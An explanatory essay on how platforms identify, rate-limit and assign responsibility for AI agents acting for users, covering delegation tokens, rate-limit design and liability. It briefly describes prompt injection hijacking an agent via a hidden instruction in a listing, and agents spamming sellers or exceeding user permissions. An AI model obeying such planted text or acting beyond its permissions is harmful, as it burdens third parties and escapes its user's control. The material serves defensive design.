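OAuth, the login standard involved in Google's OpenClaw suspensions, lets a platform distinguish Alice from her agents. Once Alice approves an agent, the marketplace issues it an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The marketplace can record whose account the token belongs to, which program received it, when it expires, and which actions it permits (its scope). The messaging agent's scope might be reading listings and sending messages.

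The program named in that record is often a whole service. If Provider A registers once and requests one token per customer, Alice's three agents from Provider A share a token, and the marketplace cannot tell them apart. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for telling a site who has logged in. In this design, one token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and limits what the agent may do. Pattison and colleagues cite the paper as a basis for verifiable links between agent and principal.

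A platform can act more precisely when an agent's scope is narrower. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) reports that agents tend to request every permission they might ever need. Cloudflare responded by letting developers mark some permissions as optional, so users can refuse them when they approve the program. If Alice had never allowed her delivery tracker to write to sellers, the marketplace could rule it out as the source of the spam and leave it alone.

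### Revoking one agent's access

Suppose that each of Alice's agents has its own token. The marketplace can then stop the one that sent the spam.

1. It looks up the token that came with the messages, which leads to the agent and to Alice's account.
2. It marks the token as revoked. It also revokes the agent's refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, because otherwise the agent could replace the old token within seconds.
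3. It refuses any further request that carries the revoked token.
4. It tells Alice which agent it stopped and why, since the agent itself may report only an error.

Alice stays logged in because her browser uses a separate credential, a session cookie. Her other four agents have their own tokens and keep working. If all five agents had used her password, the marketplace would have had to reset it to cut off one of them, which would have locked out the other four and forced Alice to choose a new password.

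Revocation may not take effect at once. Some platforms look up each token in a central record, so they can refuse it as soon as they mark it as revoked. Others issue signed tokens that their servers can check without a lookup. This is faster, but a revoked token keeps working until it expires, unless the servers also check a list of revoked tokens. An agent that sends ten messages a minute could send up to 150 more before a fifteen-minute token expired.

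To sanction Alice rather than just stop a faulty program, the marketplace would attach the restriction to her account. It could revoke all five agents' permission to send messages and refuse that permission to any new agent she adds for two weeks.

A token shows that Alice approved the agent, but not that she asked for what it did. A simple token also works for anyone who copies it. Web Bot Auth could make a copied token harder to use, because it lets an agent sign extra headers, including the one that carries its token. If the marketplace required that signature, a thief would need Provider A's private key as well as the token. The marketplace would identify the provider from the signature and the user from the token.

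A platform must also be willing to issue tokens to outside agents. When Amazon blocked Muse, for example, it was not ready to admit the agent on any terms. Cloudflare has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take its ideas on agent identity to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that it did not name the members. The draft by Meunier and Major leaves delegation to a separate specification, so sites do not yet have a common method for telling whom an agent represents.

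People disagree about how much a token should reveal. Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify the people who authorise them, because otherwise a platform cannot distinguish a legitimate delegate from an unauthorised scraper. They make an exception for content that people may view anonymously, where an agent would show only that someone had authorised it. Anonymous credentials could prove this. A token that names Alice to a marketplace where she already has an account reveals little new information, but using a single identifier for her on every site would be much more intrusive.

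### Identifiers for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more precise label, which would identify each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. Those who deal with an instance would have access to information about it. The paper compares this to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 while other records describe the model in general. One purpose is to help investigators who do not know whom to contact when a system causes harm.

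An instance identifier would help the marketplace find out what happened. Provider A could use it to locate the session that produced the messages and check what Alice had asked for. Sanctioning the instance would be much less effective, because Alice can start a new session with a new identifier in seconds. The marketplace would do better to use the identifier as evidence and apply any restriction to her account or her agents' permissions.

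### Agents in the user's own browser

None of these methods works well on an agent that operates a browser where Alice is already logged in. Its requests come from her home IP address, with her browser's User-Agent and her session cookie. They need no separate token, and they carry no signature unless the agent's developer adds one. The marketplace can attribute everything to Alice's account but can't tell which actions she took herself. Whether the law regards Alice or the agent's provider as the visitor is a separate question.

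Cloudflare's proposals concentrate on the easier case. According to Rijo, they mainly cover remotely hosted agents and deal separately with those that run on the user's device, such as OpenClaw. A local agent could identify itself voluntarily, but its developer has little reason to add this feature if platforms respond by blocking the agent, because it would get better access without identifying itself. Platforms that want disclosure will therefore have to treat agents that identify themselves at least as well as those that don't.

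The marketplace could also ask for a human only when it matters. For example, it might require Alice to confirm on her phone before her account sends its twentieth message in an hour. This would not reveal who wrote the first nineteen, but it would prevent an unattended agent from sending several hundred. Alice might approve the request without reading it, and the marketplace would need an alternative for users who cannot easily complete the check.

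Behavioural detection tries to tell people from agents by how they use a page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users on a purpose-built website, where they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The browser's technical characteristics were of limited use when several agents shared them. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the humans and from one another. Wang's system detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

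This is good evidence that agents in 2026 still behaved differently from people, but seven agents on a test site are a small sample. Developers can also change how their agents move and type, and Pattison and colleagues observe that agents can already avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that exposed earlier bots. *Whose Agent Are You?*, another 2026 paper, combines agents' behaviour with traces in network traffic to tell agent systems apart, but even a perfect result would identify the software and not the person using it.

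Even a low error rate can flag many people when most visitors are human. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 sessions on the marketplace involve agents, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the human sessions. It would flag 950 agent sessions and 990 human ones, so more than half of the flagged sessions would be human. People who use assistive technology might be flagged more often, because they may type and scroll in unusual ways. Cloudflare acknowledges that existing checks similarly give more trouble to people on mobile phones and VPNs. A behavioural signal can justify asking a visitor for confirmation, but it is too weak to justify a ban.

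The table compares the methods by the narrowest sanction each can support.

| Method | What it identifies | Narrowest sanction | Who may be wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | A machine or shared gateway | Limit or block on that address | Everyone else behind it, including other users of a hosted agent |
| User-Agent string | The name that the software presents | Block on that name | Customers of a provider whose name an impostor copied; people with the same browser |
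| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a key published at a particular address, usually the provider | Provider-level block; for a self-run agent with its own address, a block on that agent | The provider's other users |
| Account login or Hashed User ID | One account on one site | Restriction on the account, for the user and agents alike | An account holder whose password someone stole |
| Delegation token | The user, the approved agent and its permissions | Removal of one permission from one agent or from all of a user's agents | A user whose token someone copied |
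| Agent instance identifier | One running agent or session | Stopping that instance | A user whose agent received the wrong identifier |
| Behavioural detection | Probable automation, sometimes the type of agent | Request for human confirmation in one session | People who type, scroll or move the mouse unusually |

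## How should a rate limit count one person's many agents?

Once the marketplace can trace requests to Alice, it can limit how many she sends. It still has to decide whether the limit applies to each agent, to everyone who uses the same provider, or to Alice, and this choice can matter more than how high the limit is. Even with a low limit of two requests a second for each agent, Alice can double her total allowance by going from five agents to ten.

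### The token bucket

Sites commonly enforce a rate limit with a token bucket, an allowance of tokens that refills at a fixed rate up to a fixed maximum. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens agents use to log in. Each accepted request uses one token. When none are left, the site delays or refuses further requests until more tokens are added.

Two numbers define the rule, the refill rate *r* and the capacity *b*. In any period of length *t*, the site accepts at most *b* + *rt* requests, because each request uses one token and the bucket holds at most *b* tokens when the period begins and gains at most *rt* during it.

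Suppose the marketplace gives Alice a bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains two a second. After a quiet spell, her agents can send 20 requests at once, which suits an agent that opens a page of listings together. They can send at most 40 requests in ten seconds, 140 in a minute and 7,220 in an hour, so the bucket's capacity matters mainly over short periods. A simpler rule would accept 120 requests in each clock minute, but then an agent could send 120 in the last second of one minute and another 120 in the first second of the next.

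According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on controlling AI models while they are in use, Anthropic limits the organisations that use its models with token buckets, which are usage allowances that refill continuously. It sets separate limits on requests and on the amount of text going in and out. OpenAI has six such limits, and an organisation that exceeds any one of them gets an error.

### How a site tells an agent to slow down

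A site that refuses an excess request with the usual code 429 can add a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait. By then the agent has already hit the limit. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two further headers that would let it slow down earlier. In their format, the marketplace might send these lines with an ordinary successful response:

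`RateLimit-Policy: "peruser";q=100;w=60`

`RateLimit: "peruser";r=50;t=30`

The first line gives the policy of 100 requests per 60 seconds. The second gives the current allowance, so the agent should send no more than 50 requests in the next 30 seconds. The site may still reject some of those 50, and if a Retry-After header is also present, the agent should follow that instead.

The marketplace can add a partition key, a code that shows whose allowance the numbers apply to. This would help a hosted service that works for thousands of people. Provider A could see that Alice had used up her allowance, pause her agents and keep running everyone else's.

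Polli and colleagues also define three explanations that a site can attach to a refusal: the client has exceeded its quota, the site is temporarily short of capacity, or the site has detected an abnormal pattern that may be a mistake or an attack. Only the last implies that something may be wrong with the client's conduct. If sites used these labels honestly, Alice would know whether she had hit a load limit or come under suspicion. She can't tell from the status code, because the quota and abnormal-use explanations both come with 429.

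The proposal is not yet a standard. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue rated an earlier version "Not Ready" because small problems had added up, though the design seemed sound to him. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 24 November unless a newer one replaced it. Meanwhile, sites use their own headers, so an agent has to learn each site's conventions.

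GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, explains in *Rate limits for the REST API* what a program should do after the site refuses its request. Agents could follow much the same procedure on other platforms.

1. The agent stops sending requests. If there is a Retry-After header, it waits for the stated number of seconds.
2. If there isn't one but the headers show that no allowance remains, it waits until the reset time they give.
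3. If it has neither piece of information, it waits at least a minute.
4. If the site refuses it again, it waits longer each time, for example two minutes and then four, and gives up after a set number of attempts.

GitHub warns that it may ban a program that keeps sending requests while rate limited. It also answers some excess requests with code 403, the same code Google sent to the suspended OpenClaw users, so an agent should read the whole response before telling its user that the site has banned them.

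If all five of Alice's agents wait exactly 60 seconds, they will retry at the same time and may hit the limit again, so each should add a small random delay. They should also tell her about any long wait and not try to get around it, such as by opening a second account.

### Agents, providers or users?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, limited each agent separately, so a person with more agents could post more comments. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that from 31 January 2026 the site's rules allowed each agent 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. At about the same time, the security company Wiz discovered an exposed database in which 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that nothing limited how fast a person could register more.

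Someone with 88 agents could therefore post 8,800 comments a day without any agent breaking the rule. Few owners probably came close, because most registered agents seem to have done little. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 121,000 agents, less than a tenth of those registered, wrote a post during 40 days of data collection. But the rule didn't really limit anyone who wanted to flood the site, and it gave everyone else a reason to register another agent whenever they used up their daily comments.

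A limit per provider removes that incentive, but it makes unrelated customers share one allowance. Reddit sets its limit per registered app. Bundzylo (2026), in *Reddit API Rate Limits in 2026*, reports that an app with free access may send 100 queries a minute, averaged over ten minutes. If Provider A registered one app and 500 of its customers were active, each could send one query every five minutes if they shared the allowance equally. One customer whose agent sent 100 a minute would leave nothing for the other 499.

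Provider A could prevent this by limiting its own customers, but Reddit would have to trust it to do so. Limits based on the signatures that Meunier and Major propose have the same weakness, because all of a hosted service's customers share one signing address. Guerreiro and colleagues propose letting a provider explain in its public description how sites can slow down the provider's agents. They have not settled the format, and the entry would cover the whole service.

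GitHub counts requests by user. Requests from all the apps a person has authorised to act for them, and from the person's own scripts, count towards one allowance of 5,000 an hour, so starting another agent doesn't give the user any more requests. Other people who use the same app keep their full allowances.

A high limit on each provider is still useful in case a faulty update makes every customer's agent repeat its requests. A site can enforce this limit alongside one on each user by accepting a request only if both the user and the provider have allowance left.

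The table lists some limits that platforms had set by 2026. The figure for requests to Moltbook comes from *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), another study of the site, and the Anthropic figure comes from *Beyond Training*.

| Platform and activity | What the limit counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, requests after login | One user, across all apps | 5,000 an hour |
| GitHub, requests without login | One IP address | 60 an hour |
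| GitHub, new content | API requests and actions on the website together | Generally 80 a minute and 500 an hour |
| Reddit, free access | One registered app | 100 queries a minute, averaged over ten minutes |
| Moltbook, comments | One agent | 100 a day, at least 20 seconds apart |
| Moltbook, first 24 hours | One new agent | 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community |
| Moltbook, requests | Not stated | About 100 a minute |
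| Anthropic, managed agents | One organisation | 300 creation requests and 600 read requests a minute |

GitHub limits visitors who have not logged in to 60 requests an hour per IP address, so strangers who share an address also share the limit. Cryptographic credentials could let a site count such visitors individually without learning who they are.

### Sharing one allowance among five agents

A single limit shared by all of Alice's agents protects other people from them but doesn't protect the agents from one another. On GitHub, for example, apps belonging to certain large customers may make 15,000 requests an hour for a user, while the user's own scripts may make 5,000. Both count toward the same total, so if such an app makes 10,000 requests, the scripts can't make any more that hour, but the app can.

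Suppose Alice may make two requests a second in total. The agents that track deliveries, manage her sales and make payments each try to send one request every ten seconds. The agents that search listings and write to sellers each try to send two a second. If the marketplace served requests in order of arrival, the two busy agents could delay a payment.

Max-min fair sharing avoids this by dividing the allowance so that no agent can get more without taking from an agent that has the same amount or less. For Alice, the calculation takes three steps.

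1. Divide two requests a second equally among the five agents, which gives each 0.4.
2. Three agents want only 0.1, so give them that. They use 0.3 between them and leave 1.7.
3. Divide the 1.7 between the other two, which gives each 0.85. Both want more than that, so nothing is left to redistribute.

The table compares this result with three simpler rules, in requests per second.

| Rule | Each of the three quiet agents | Each of the two busy agents | Total |
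|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents want | 0.1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Separate limit of 1 for each agent | 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Fixed share of 0.4 for each agent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Shares of 2 in proportion to demand | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2 |
| Max-min fair shares of 2 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 2 |

Five separate limits of one a second already let Alice exceed two, and would allow up to five if all her agents were busy. A sixth agent would raise the maximum to six. Fixed shares keep her within her limit but leave almost half of it unused, because the busy agents can't use the unused parts of the quiet agents' shares.

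Proportional sharing leaves no capacity unused, but an agent can get a larger share by overstating its demand. If the search agent asked for 20 requests a second instead of two, it would get 1.79, and each quiet agent would drop to about one request every two minutes. Under max-min sharing, asking for more would not change any agent's share.

Alice could still change the shares by splitting a busy agent in two. If she split her search agent, the three busy agents would get about 0.57 each, so the two search agents would have 1.13 between them and the messaging agent would have less than before. But her total would still be two, so she could crowd out only her own tasks. This is the main advantage of placing the agents' limits inside hers.

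The marketplace can keep a queue for each agent and take one request from each in turn, skipping empty queues. This gives approximately max-min shares if the requests take similar amounts of work, and it doesn't require knowing the agents' demands in advance. Alice might also want to set priorities, because the marketplace can't tell whether she cares more about finding a lens or selling one.

Alice should still be able to open a page herself when her agents have used the whole allowance. GitHub counts what people do on its website towards its limits on new content, so an agent there can use up an allowance that its owner needs. The marketplace could serve Alice's own clicks first, but an agent operating her browser would get the same priority. The marketplace can give each agent a separate share only if each has its own credentials. If all five use her password, it can enforce only the overall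 limit.

### Limits by cost and consequence

A rate limit can weight requests by what they do, so that making a payment counts for more than viewing a listing. For some of its limits, GitHub counts most requests that read something as one point and most that create, change or delete something as five. A limit of 900 points a minute therefore allows 900 reads or 180 changes.

A single request can also require a lot of work. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* gives the example of a query for 100 repositories (project folders), 50 issues in each and 60 labels on each issue. GitHub needs one operation to find the repositories, 100 to find their issues and 5,000 to find the labels, for a total of 5,101. It divides that total by 100 and rounds the result, so the query counts as 51 points.

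These points mostly measure the load on GitHub's computers, which is a poor guide to the harm an agent can do to people. A message to a seller takes the marketplace almost no computing to deliver, but several hundred can ruin a seller's evening. Suppose the marketplace gave Alice 7,200 points an hour and counted each message as five. Her agents could then send 1,440 messages an hour if they read nothing. Counting each message as more points would not solve this, because a number high enough to protect sellers would let a few messages use up her allowance for browsing.

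It is better to give messages a separate limit, such as ten an hour. For payments, the marketplace could limit both the number of payments and the amount of money spent, and ask Alice to confirm any payment above a set sum. GitHub's separate caps on new content are closer to this approach. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, recommends lower limits for costly operations and separate limits for reading and writing. It also requires that a refused request have no side effects. Otherwise, a payment agent that retried after a 429 might pay twice.

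On 8 February 2026, Moltbook set limits by type of action for new agents, allowing them three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that average first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96, and they attribute the drop to the restrictions.

Their own figures suggest that something else contributed to the decline. Posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, which is still above the supposed maximum of three. Almost all of the decline was therefore in other actions, mainly comments, which fell far below the permitted 20. In the same week, bulk posting surged on Moltbook, comments collapsed across the site, and many more new agents joined than in the week before. The restrictions probably reduced activity, but the new agents may also have been of a different kind, so 88% is too high an estimate of the effect.

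A platform can also limit how much an agent does at once. GitHub allows no more than 100 simultaneous requests, and Polli and colleagues include simultaneous requests among the units a site can use for a quota. Such a cap does not fix the total number of requests, because 100 at a time still allows 200 a second if each takes half a second. It is most useful for tasks that are slow or that keep others from using something. For example, if the marketplace holds an item while a buyer checks out, it might let Alice's agents hold only two items at once, so that they can't reserve every copy of a lens while they compare prices.

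### Charging for heavy use

A platform can also give every user a free allowance and charge for requests above it, so that someone with a good reason to send more can pay for the extra load. Fees work less well against harm to other people, because a spammer may be willing to pay the marketplace while the sellers have to deal with the spam. The marketplace should therefore not let Alice pay to send extra unsolicited messages, even if its servers could handle them.

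JPMorgan Chase has gone further and charges data aggregators, intermediaries such as Plaid, from the first request. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025) reported that the planned fees depended on how the data was used and were higher for companies focused on payments. A JPMorgan manager later said that the bank charges per call, not per month, according to Payments Dive. By November 2025, the bank had signed contracts with the companies behind more than 95% of its data requests (CNBC, cited in Nawrocki's *JPMorgan, Fintechs Agree on Payments for Customer Data*, 2025).

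JPMorgan's case for charging rested partly on figures from an internal memo that CNBC had seen. Finextra's *Plaid to pay JPMorgan for access to customer data* reports that the bank received 1.89 billion requests from intermediaries in June 2025, and that customers had initiated 13% of them for transactions. Of Plaid's requests alone, customers had initiated 6%.

Some of the other 87% may still have been useful. If a customer asks a budgeting app to warn them before they overdraw, the app has to check the balance while they are doing something else, and the bank would not count that check as initiated by the customer. The memo also came from a company that was about to charge for the traffic. It does show how much automated checking can add up when each check costs the intermediary nothing. A fee per call gives Plaid a reason to check less often, but the bank charges Plaid rather than the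 customer, so a heavy user may pay no more than a light one.

### Is "no more than a human could do" a fair limit?

Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the web traffic of a human user. The engineer quoted by IBM gave a similar estimate of about 20 searches per question. Neither figure is a measurement, and the ratio must vary greatly between tasks. For example, an agent paying one bill may load fewer pages than a person who has trouble finding the payment page.

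If the figure is roughly right, its effect on total traffic depends on how many people use agents. Suppose all users generate the same traffic until they switch to agents, and then generate 20 times as much. If 1% of users switch, total traffic rises by 19%, which many sites could absorb. If 10% switch, it almost triples. A platform could therefore set a generous limit for agents while few people use them and still need a stricter one two years later.

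Serving 20 times as many requests doesn't necessarily cost a site 20 times as much. Pattison and colleagues mention that agents may fetch only a page's HTML without loading the page in a full browser, so the site doesn't have to send the images. There is no such saving when an agent uses a full browser.

Some of the traffic also comes from how often developers tell agents to check for news. On 5 February, Moltbook's instructions changed from a check every few hours to one every 30 minutes, although the agents' owners were no more interested in the news than before. *In JPMorgan’s Deal With Plaid, the Giants Win* (Rubinstein, 2025) cites Bank of America data showing that bank customers log in to their apps about twice every three days. An app that refreshed their data four times a day would visit six times as often. Platforms could reduce such traffic without refusing any requests by notifying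 agents of changes. If a parcel moved only twice, Alice's delivery tracker would then not need to check on it every ten minutes, or 144 times a day.

The most obvious baseline is what the user could do by hand. Pattison and colleagues take a similar view, saying that an agent should be subject to the limits that would also constrain its user. *Towards an Agent-First Web*, a 2026 proposal for redesigning websites around agents, applies the same idea to access. It recommends that sites limit agents' requests by default and block only malicious behaviour. An anonymous personal agent would get the same free access as an anonymous human visitor, and an agent that logs in would get whatever its user's subscription includes. Each site would set its own limits.

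Equal treatment is easy to defend but hard to turn into a number. A person can open a page every second for a minute or two. An agent that kept up this pace all day would open 86,400 pages, which no person could do. A limit based on human ability therefore needs a daily total as well as a maximum speed, and the platform has to decide whether to base the limit on a typical person or a very determined one.

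A strict version would also remove much of the reason for having an agent. People ask agents to compare 200 listings because they don't have time to do it themselves. If the marketplace has spare capacity, stopping the agent after 30 listings protects nobody. The limit on reading should therefore depend on what the servers can handle and what the extra traffic costs. This doesn't settle whether the law should set such limits or the fees for exceeding them.

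Human ability is a better guide for actions that demand other people's attention. Sellers can answer only so many enquiries, and a buyer's agent doesn't increase that number. If Alice would have written to ten sellers in an evening, a limit of 20 messages leaves her agent room to be useful but stops it from sending several hundred. The marketplace might reasonably apply the same limit to messages she types herself, since they take sellers just as long to read. It would then not need to find out whether she or her agent wrote each message.

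### Shared accounts, businesses and disabled users

A platform that sets a limit per user assumes that each account belongs to one person. If Alice shares her account with her partner and two children, four people and all their agents have to share two requests a second. The marketplace could let the household add members to the account, each with their own allowance and agents. It would need to check that the members exist, or Alice could add fake ones to raise her limit.

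Businesses have the same problem on a larger scale. GitHub lets an app installed for an organisation make at least 5,000 requests an hour. If the organisation has more than 20 users, GitHub adds 50 requests for each user, and it has a similar rule for repositories. The total is capped at 12,500, which limits how much an organisation can gain by adding fictitious staff. Organisations on GitHub's enterprise service get 15,000. A marketplace could likewise offer dealers a business account with a higher limit, provided that each employee's agents have their own share and can't use up everyone else's.

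Higher limits for a business are fair when it has more people or pays for the extra load. They are harder to justify for actions that affect others. A camera dealer may need to answer 500 enquiries a day, and the marketplace could allow that without also allowing 500 unsolicited offers by limiting replies and first messages separately. This would help ordinary users too.

Disabled users may reach a limit sooner because an agent does everything for them, including tasks that Alice does by hand. An agent may also need several attempts at a page it wasn't designed to handle. A limit that briefly delays Alice could stop someone with no other practical way to use the site from shopping for the rest of the evening.

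Pattison and colleagues argue that blocking users' agents is hard to reconcile with the legal protection of screen readers, which read a page aloud. The comparison supports allowing agents, but it doesn't establish how many requests they may make. A screen reader normally works on a page the browser has already loaded, so it adds little or no traffic, while an agent may open 20 more pages.

The marketplace could exempt people who prove a disability, but they would have to disclose private medical information to buy a lens. It would do better to set the ordinary limit high enough for someone who delegates everything to agents, and let any user ask for more without giving a medical reason. It could also reserve a small number of requests for essential steps, such as completing or cancelling an order, so that an agent that has used up its allowance on searches can still finish the task.

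All these users need to know what the limits are. GitHub publishes most of its numbers, but it doesn't disclose how much some requests count toward the limits, gives users no way to check how close they are to its secondary limits, and says that it may apply those limits for undisclosed reasons. There is a case for some secrecy, because an attacker could use exact figures to overload a site, and Polli and colleagues advise against revealing operating capacity to untrusted parties. But a site can tell Alice how much of her allowance remains without revealing its servers' capacity. Otherwise, even a careful agent may exceed a limit that neither it nor Alice had any way to check.

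## Who should answer for a misbehaving agent: the agent, its provider or its user?

The marketplace can trace several hundred messages to Alice's account and cap what her agents send, but neither step proves that she did anything wrong. Before taking any lasting measure, it has to decide who should answer for the messages by losing access or paying to put things right. That could be Alice, Provider A or, in some proposals, the agent itself, though a stranger may also be to blame.

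### Five causes of the same messages

The sellers would have received the same messages in each of these cases.

1. Alice ordered them. She told the agent to write to every seller of a certain lens and keep writing until they answered.
2. Alice supervised carelessly. She asked for a better price, set no limit on messages and went to bed.
3. Provider A's product had a defect. After an update, its agents stopped recording which sellers they had already contacted.
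4. Text on a web page hijacked the agent. Someone hid an instruction in a listing that told any agent reading it to write to other sellers. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from other text, as the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in an analysis of a Senate bill on agents.
5. A thief stole the agent's access token and used it to send the messages.

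Economists who study law often assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. The table shows the results of that test and what the marketplace might learn within an hour.

| Cause | Cheapest prevention | What the marketplace can see quickly | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's order | Alice doesn't give it | One account misbehaving, perhaps after earlier warnings | Restriction on all her agents |
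| Careless supervision | Alice sets a message limit, or Provider A switches one on by default | One account misbehaving | Message cap or human confirmation |
| Product defect | Provider A tests its update | The same fault in many of Provider A's customers | No messaging by Provider A's agents until it repairs them |
| Hijacking | Provider A makes its agents more resistant, or the marketplace screens listings | Agents from several providers misbehaving after opening one listing | Removal of the listing, action against its author and a pause for affected agents |
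| Stolen token | Whoever held the token protects it | Requests from an unfamiliar address or device | Revocation of the token, with no penalty for Alice |

Suppose a platform finds that Alice's agent, supplied by Provider A, has sent too many messages. Restricting Alice works best if she ordered the messages, because she can stop. It also does some good if she was careless. But if Provider A ships its agent without a message limit, a thousand other customers may make the same mistake, and changing one default is easier than teaching a thousand people to check the setting. Only a sanction on Provider A gives the company a reason to change the default.

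If the product has a defect, restricting Alice stops only her agent's messages. She can't repair the agent, though she might switch to Provider B. A provider-level block on messaging fits this case because the defect affects every customer's agent.

A hijacked agent should be paused, because the hidden instruction may still be in its memory. Alice would mainly learn from a longer penalty not to let agents read listings, which is most of what she wants an agent for. If a token is stolen, the marketplace has to revoke it at once, but a further penalty would hurt the victim while the thief moved on to another token. Wikipedia's blocking policy likewise lets administrators block an account as an emergency measure when someone other than its owner seems to be using it.

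Patterns across accounts can help distinguish these causes. Suppose that 2,000 of Provider A's customers use the marketplace and that sellers normally complain about two of them a week. If 300 draw complaints in the hour after an update, the update is almost certainly the cause. A complaint about Alice alone is less informative, because a rare defect may affect one customer at a time. If the hidden instruction was on another website, the marketplace has no record of the agent reading it.

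A deliberate order from Alice and a careless instruction are the hardest causes to tell apart, because they differ only in what she typed. She and Provider A may have a record of that, but each has an interest in blaming the other. Since an agent can send several hundred messages in minutes, the marketplace has to stop the messages before it knows the cause and decide on any longer sanction afterwards.

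### Should the user answer whatever the cause?

There is a good argument for always holding Alice answerable. She chose the agent, she gains from it, and the marketplace can reach her through her account. If she could escape by blaming the software, so could every spammer, because the marketplace can't see what instructions users gave their agents. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, warn that an owner may avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, which lets the owner keep the benefits while other people bear the risk.

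The argument for a right to delegate supports the same conclusion. Pattison and colleagues regard an agent, much like a browser, as a means for users to exercise their own entitlement. A user who claims access on that basis can hardly deny responsibility for what the agent does with it.

The chat network Libera.Chat arrives at a similar rule by assuming that a language model may take any action that the software around it allows (*Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, 2026). Someone who gives an agent the ability to join channels therefore can't use the excuse that nobody told it to join one. Several people who ran agents there had nevertheless sent emails suggesting that they thought the policy did not cover their software, and even a strict rule won't make people more careful if they don't realise that it applies to them.

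The main argument against holding users responsible is that most of them can't inspect or control the model. Alice can check her agent's settings and watch it complete a hundred tasks, but this may not reveal what it will do on the next one. Leibo and colleagues compare agents with simpler machines, such as cars. A driver answers for a crash if the car worked as specified, but the manufacturer may be at fault if it installed the brakes badly. Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign because one company may supply the base model, another may adjust it and a third may provide the data.

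The user may also be a victim. Pattison and colleagues treat any act outside what the user permitted as wrongdoing, and give the example of an agent that gathers training data for its provider. If the marketplace punished the user for that, the provider would go unpunished even though it benefited.

Under strict responsibility, Alice would answer for whatever her agent did, whereas under responsibility for lack of care she would answer only if she had neglected a reasonable precaution. Suppose that an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each month of pestering 300 sellers, each of whom loses a dollar's worth of time, so the expected harm is $6 a month. A message cap would take Alice a dollar's worth of effort a month and reduce the chance to 0.5%, preventing $4.50 of the expected harm. Reading every message would prevent the remaining $1.50 but take $20 worth of her time.

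It makes sense for Alice to set the cap but not to read every message. Either rule gives her a reason to do that, provided the sanction is about as severe as the harm. If something goes wrong despite the cap, Alice bears the loss under strict responsibility, while the sellers bear it under the other rule. Strict responsibility also encourages her to choose a more reliable agent, and the marketplace doesn't have to find out which precautions she took.

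A much harsher sanction, such as an account suspension that would cost Alice $5,000 in sales, would cost her $25 a month on average if the monthly risk were 0.5%. She would then do better to give up the agent or to spend $20 worth of time reading every message, even though reading them prevents only $1.50 of harm to the sellers.

This favours strict responsibility for mild measures and requiring fault for severe ones. The marketplace can fairly pause Alice's agents or cap their messages whatever the cause, because she loses little and the sellers need protection immediately. Before it suspends her account, it should have evidence that she ordered the messages or failed to take a precaution she could reasonably have known about. Google skipped that step when it suspended OpenClaw users, some of whom had not known they were breaking its terms.

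### Sharing the burden with the provider

The marketplace can divide responsibility between Alice and Provider A according to what each controls. Alice decides what to ask for, which permissions to grant and how to respond to a warning. Provider A chooses the default settings and decides how thoroughly to test the agent and how to protect it against hijacking.

A provider's record may reveal a problem even if each incident looks like one customer's mistake. Suppose the marketplace receives complaints about the agents of five in every 1,000 Provider A users and one in every 1,000 Provider B users, for the same kind of task. Poor defaults are a more likely explanation than Provider A having more careless customers. The marketplace would have to compare similar users, since dealers send more messages than occasional buyers. It could then set a lower message limit for Provider A's agents until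 their complaint rate fell.

Libera.Chat's staff may ban software that tends to break the network's rules because users misconfigure it. This pushes developers to make safe configuration easier, but it also removes agents whose users configured them properly.

The marketplace needs a reliable record of what happened to divide responsibility. The AI AGENT Act, a bill pending in the US Senate, would require providers to keep auditable records in real time and to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that regulators could deregister providers that did not comply, but that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Even a perfect record would not resolve that dispute, because the instruction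 was vague enough to allow the agent's reading.

A marketplace could create a similar incentive without a new law. It would hold Alice responsible if Provider A produced a log showing that she ordered the messages, and would count the incident against Provider A if it kept no log. The rest of the log may contain private information, so Provider A should disclose only the relevant instructions and tell Alice that it has done so.

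### Can a platform sanction the agent itself?

Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that an agent itself should sometimes answer for harm. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and assign where it is useful, so their argument doesn't depend on agents being conscious. Their example is maritime law, in which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They are mainly concerned with agents that have no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

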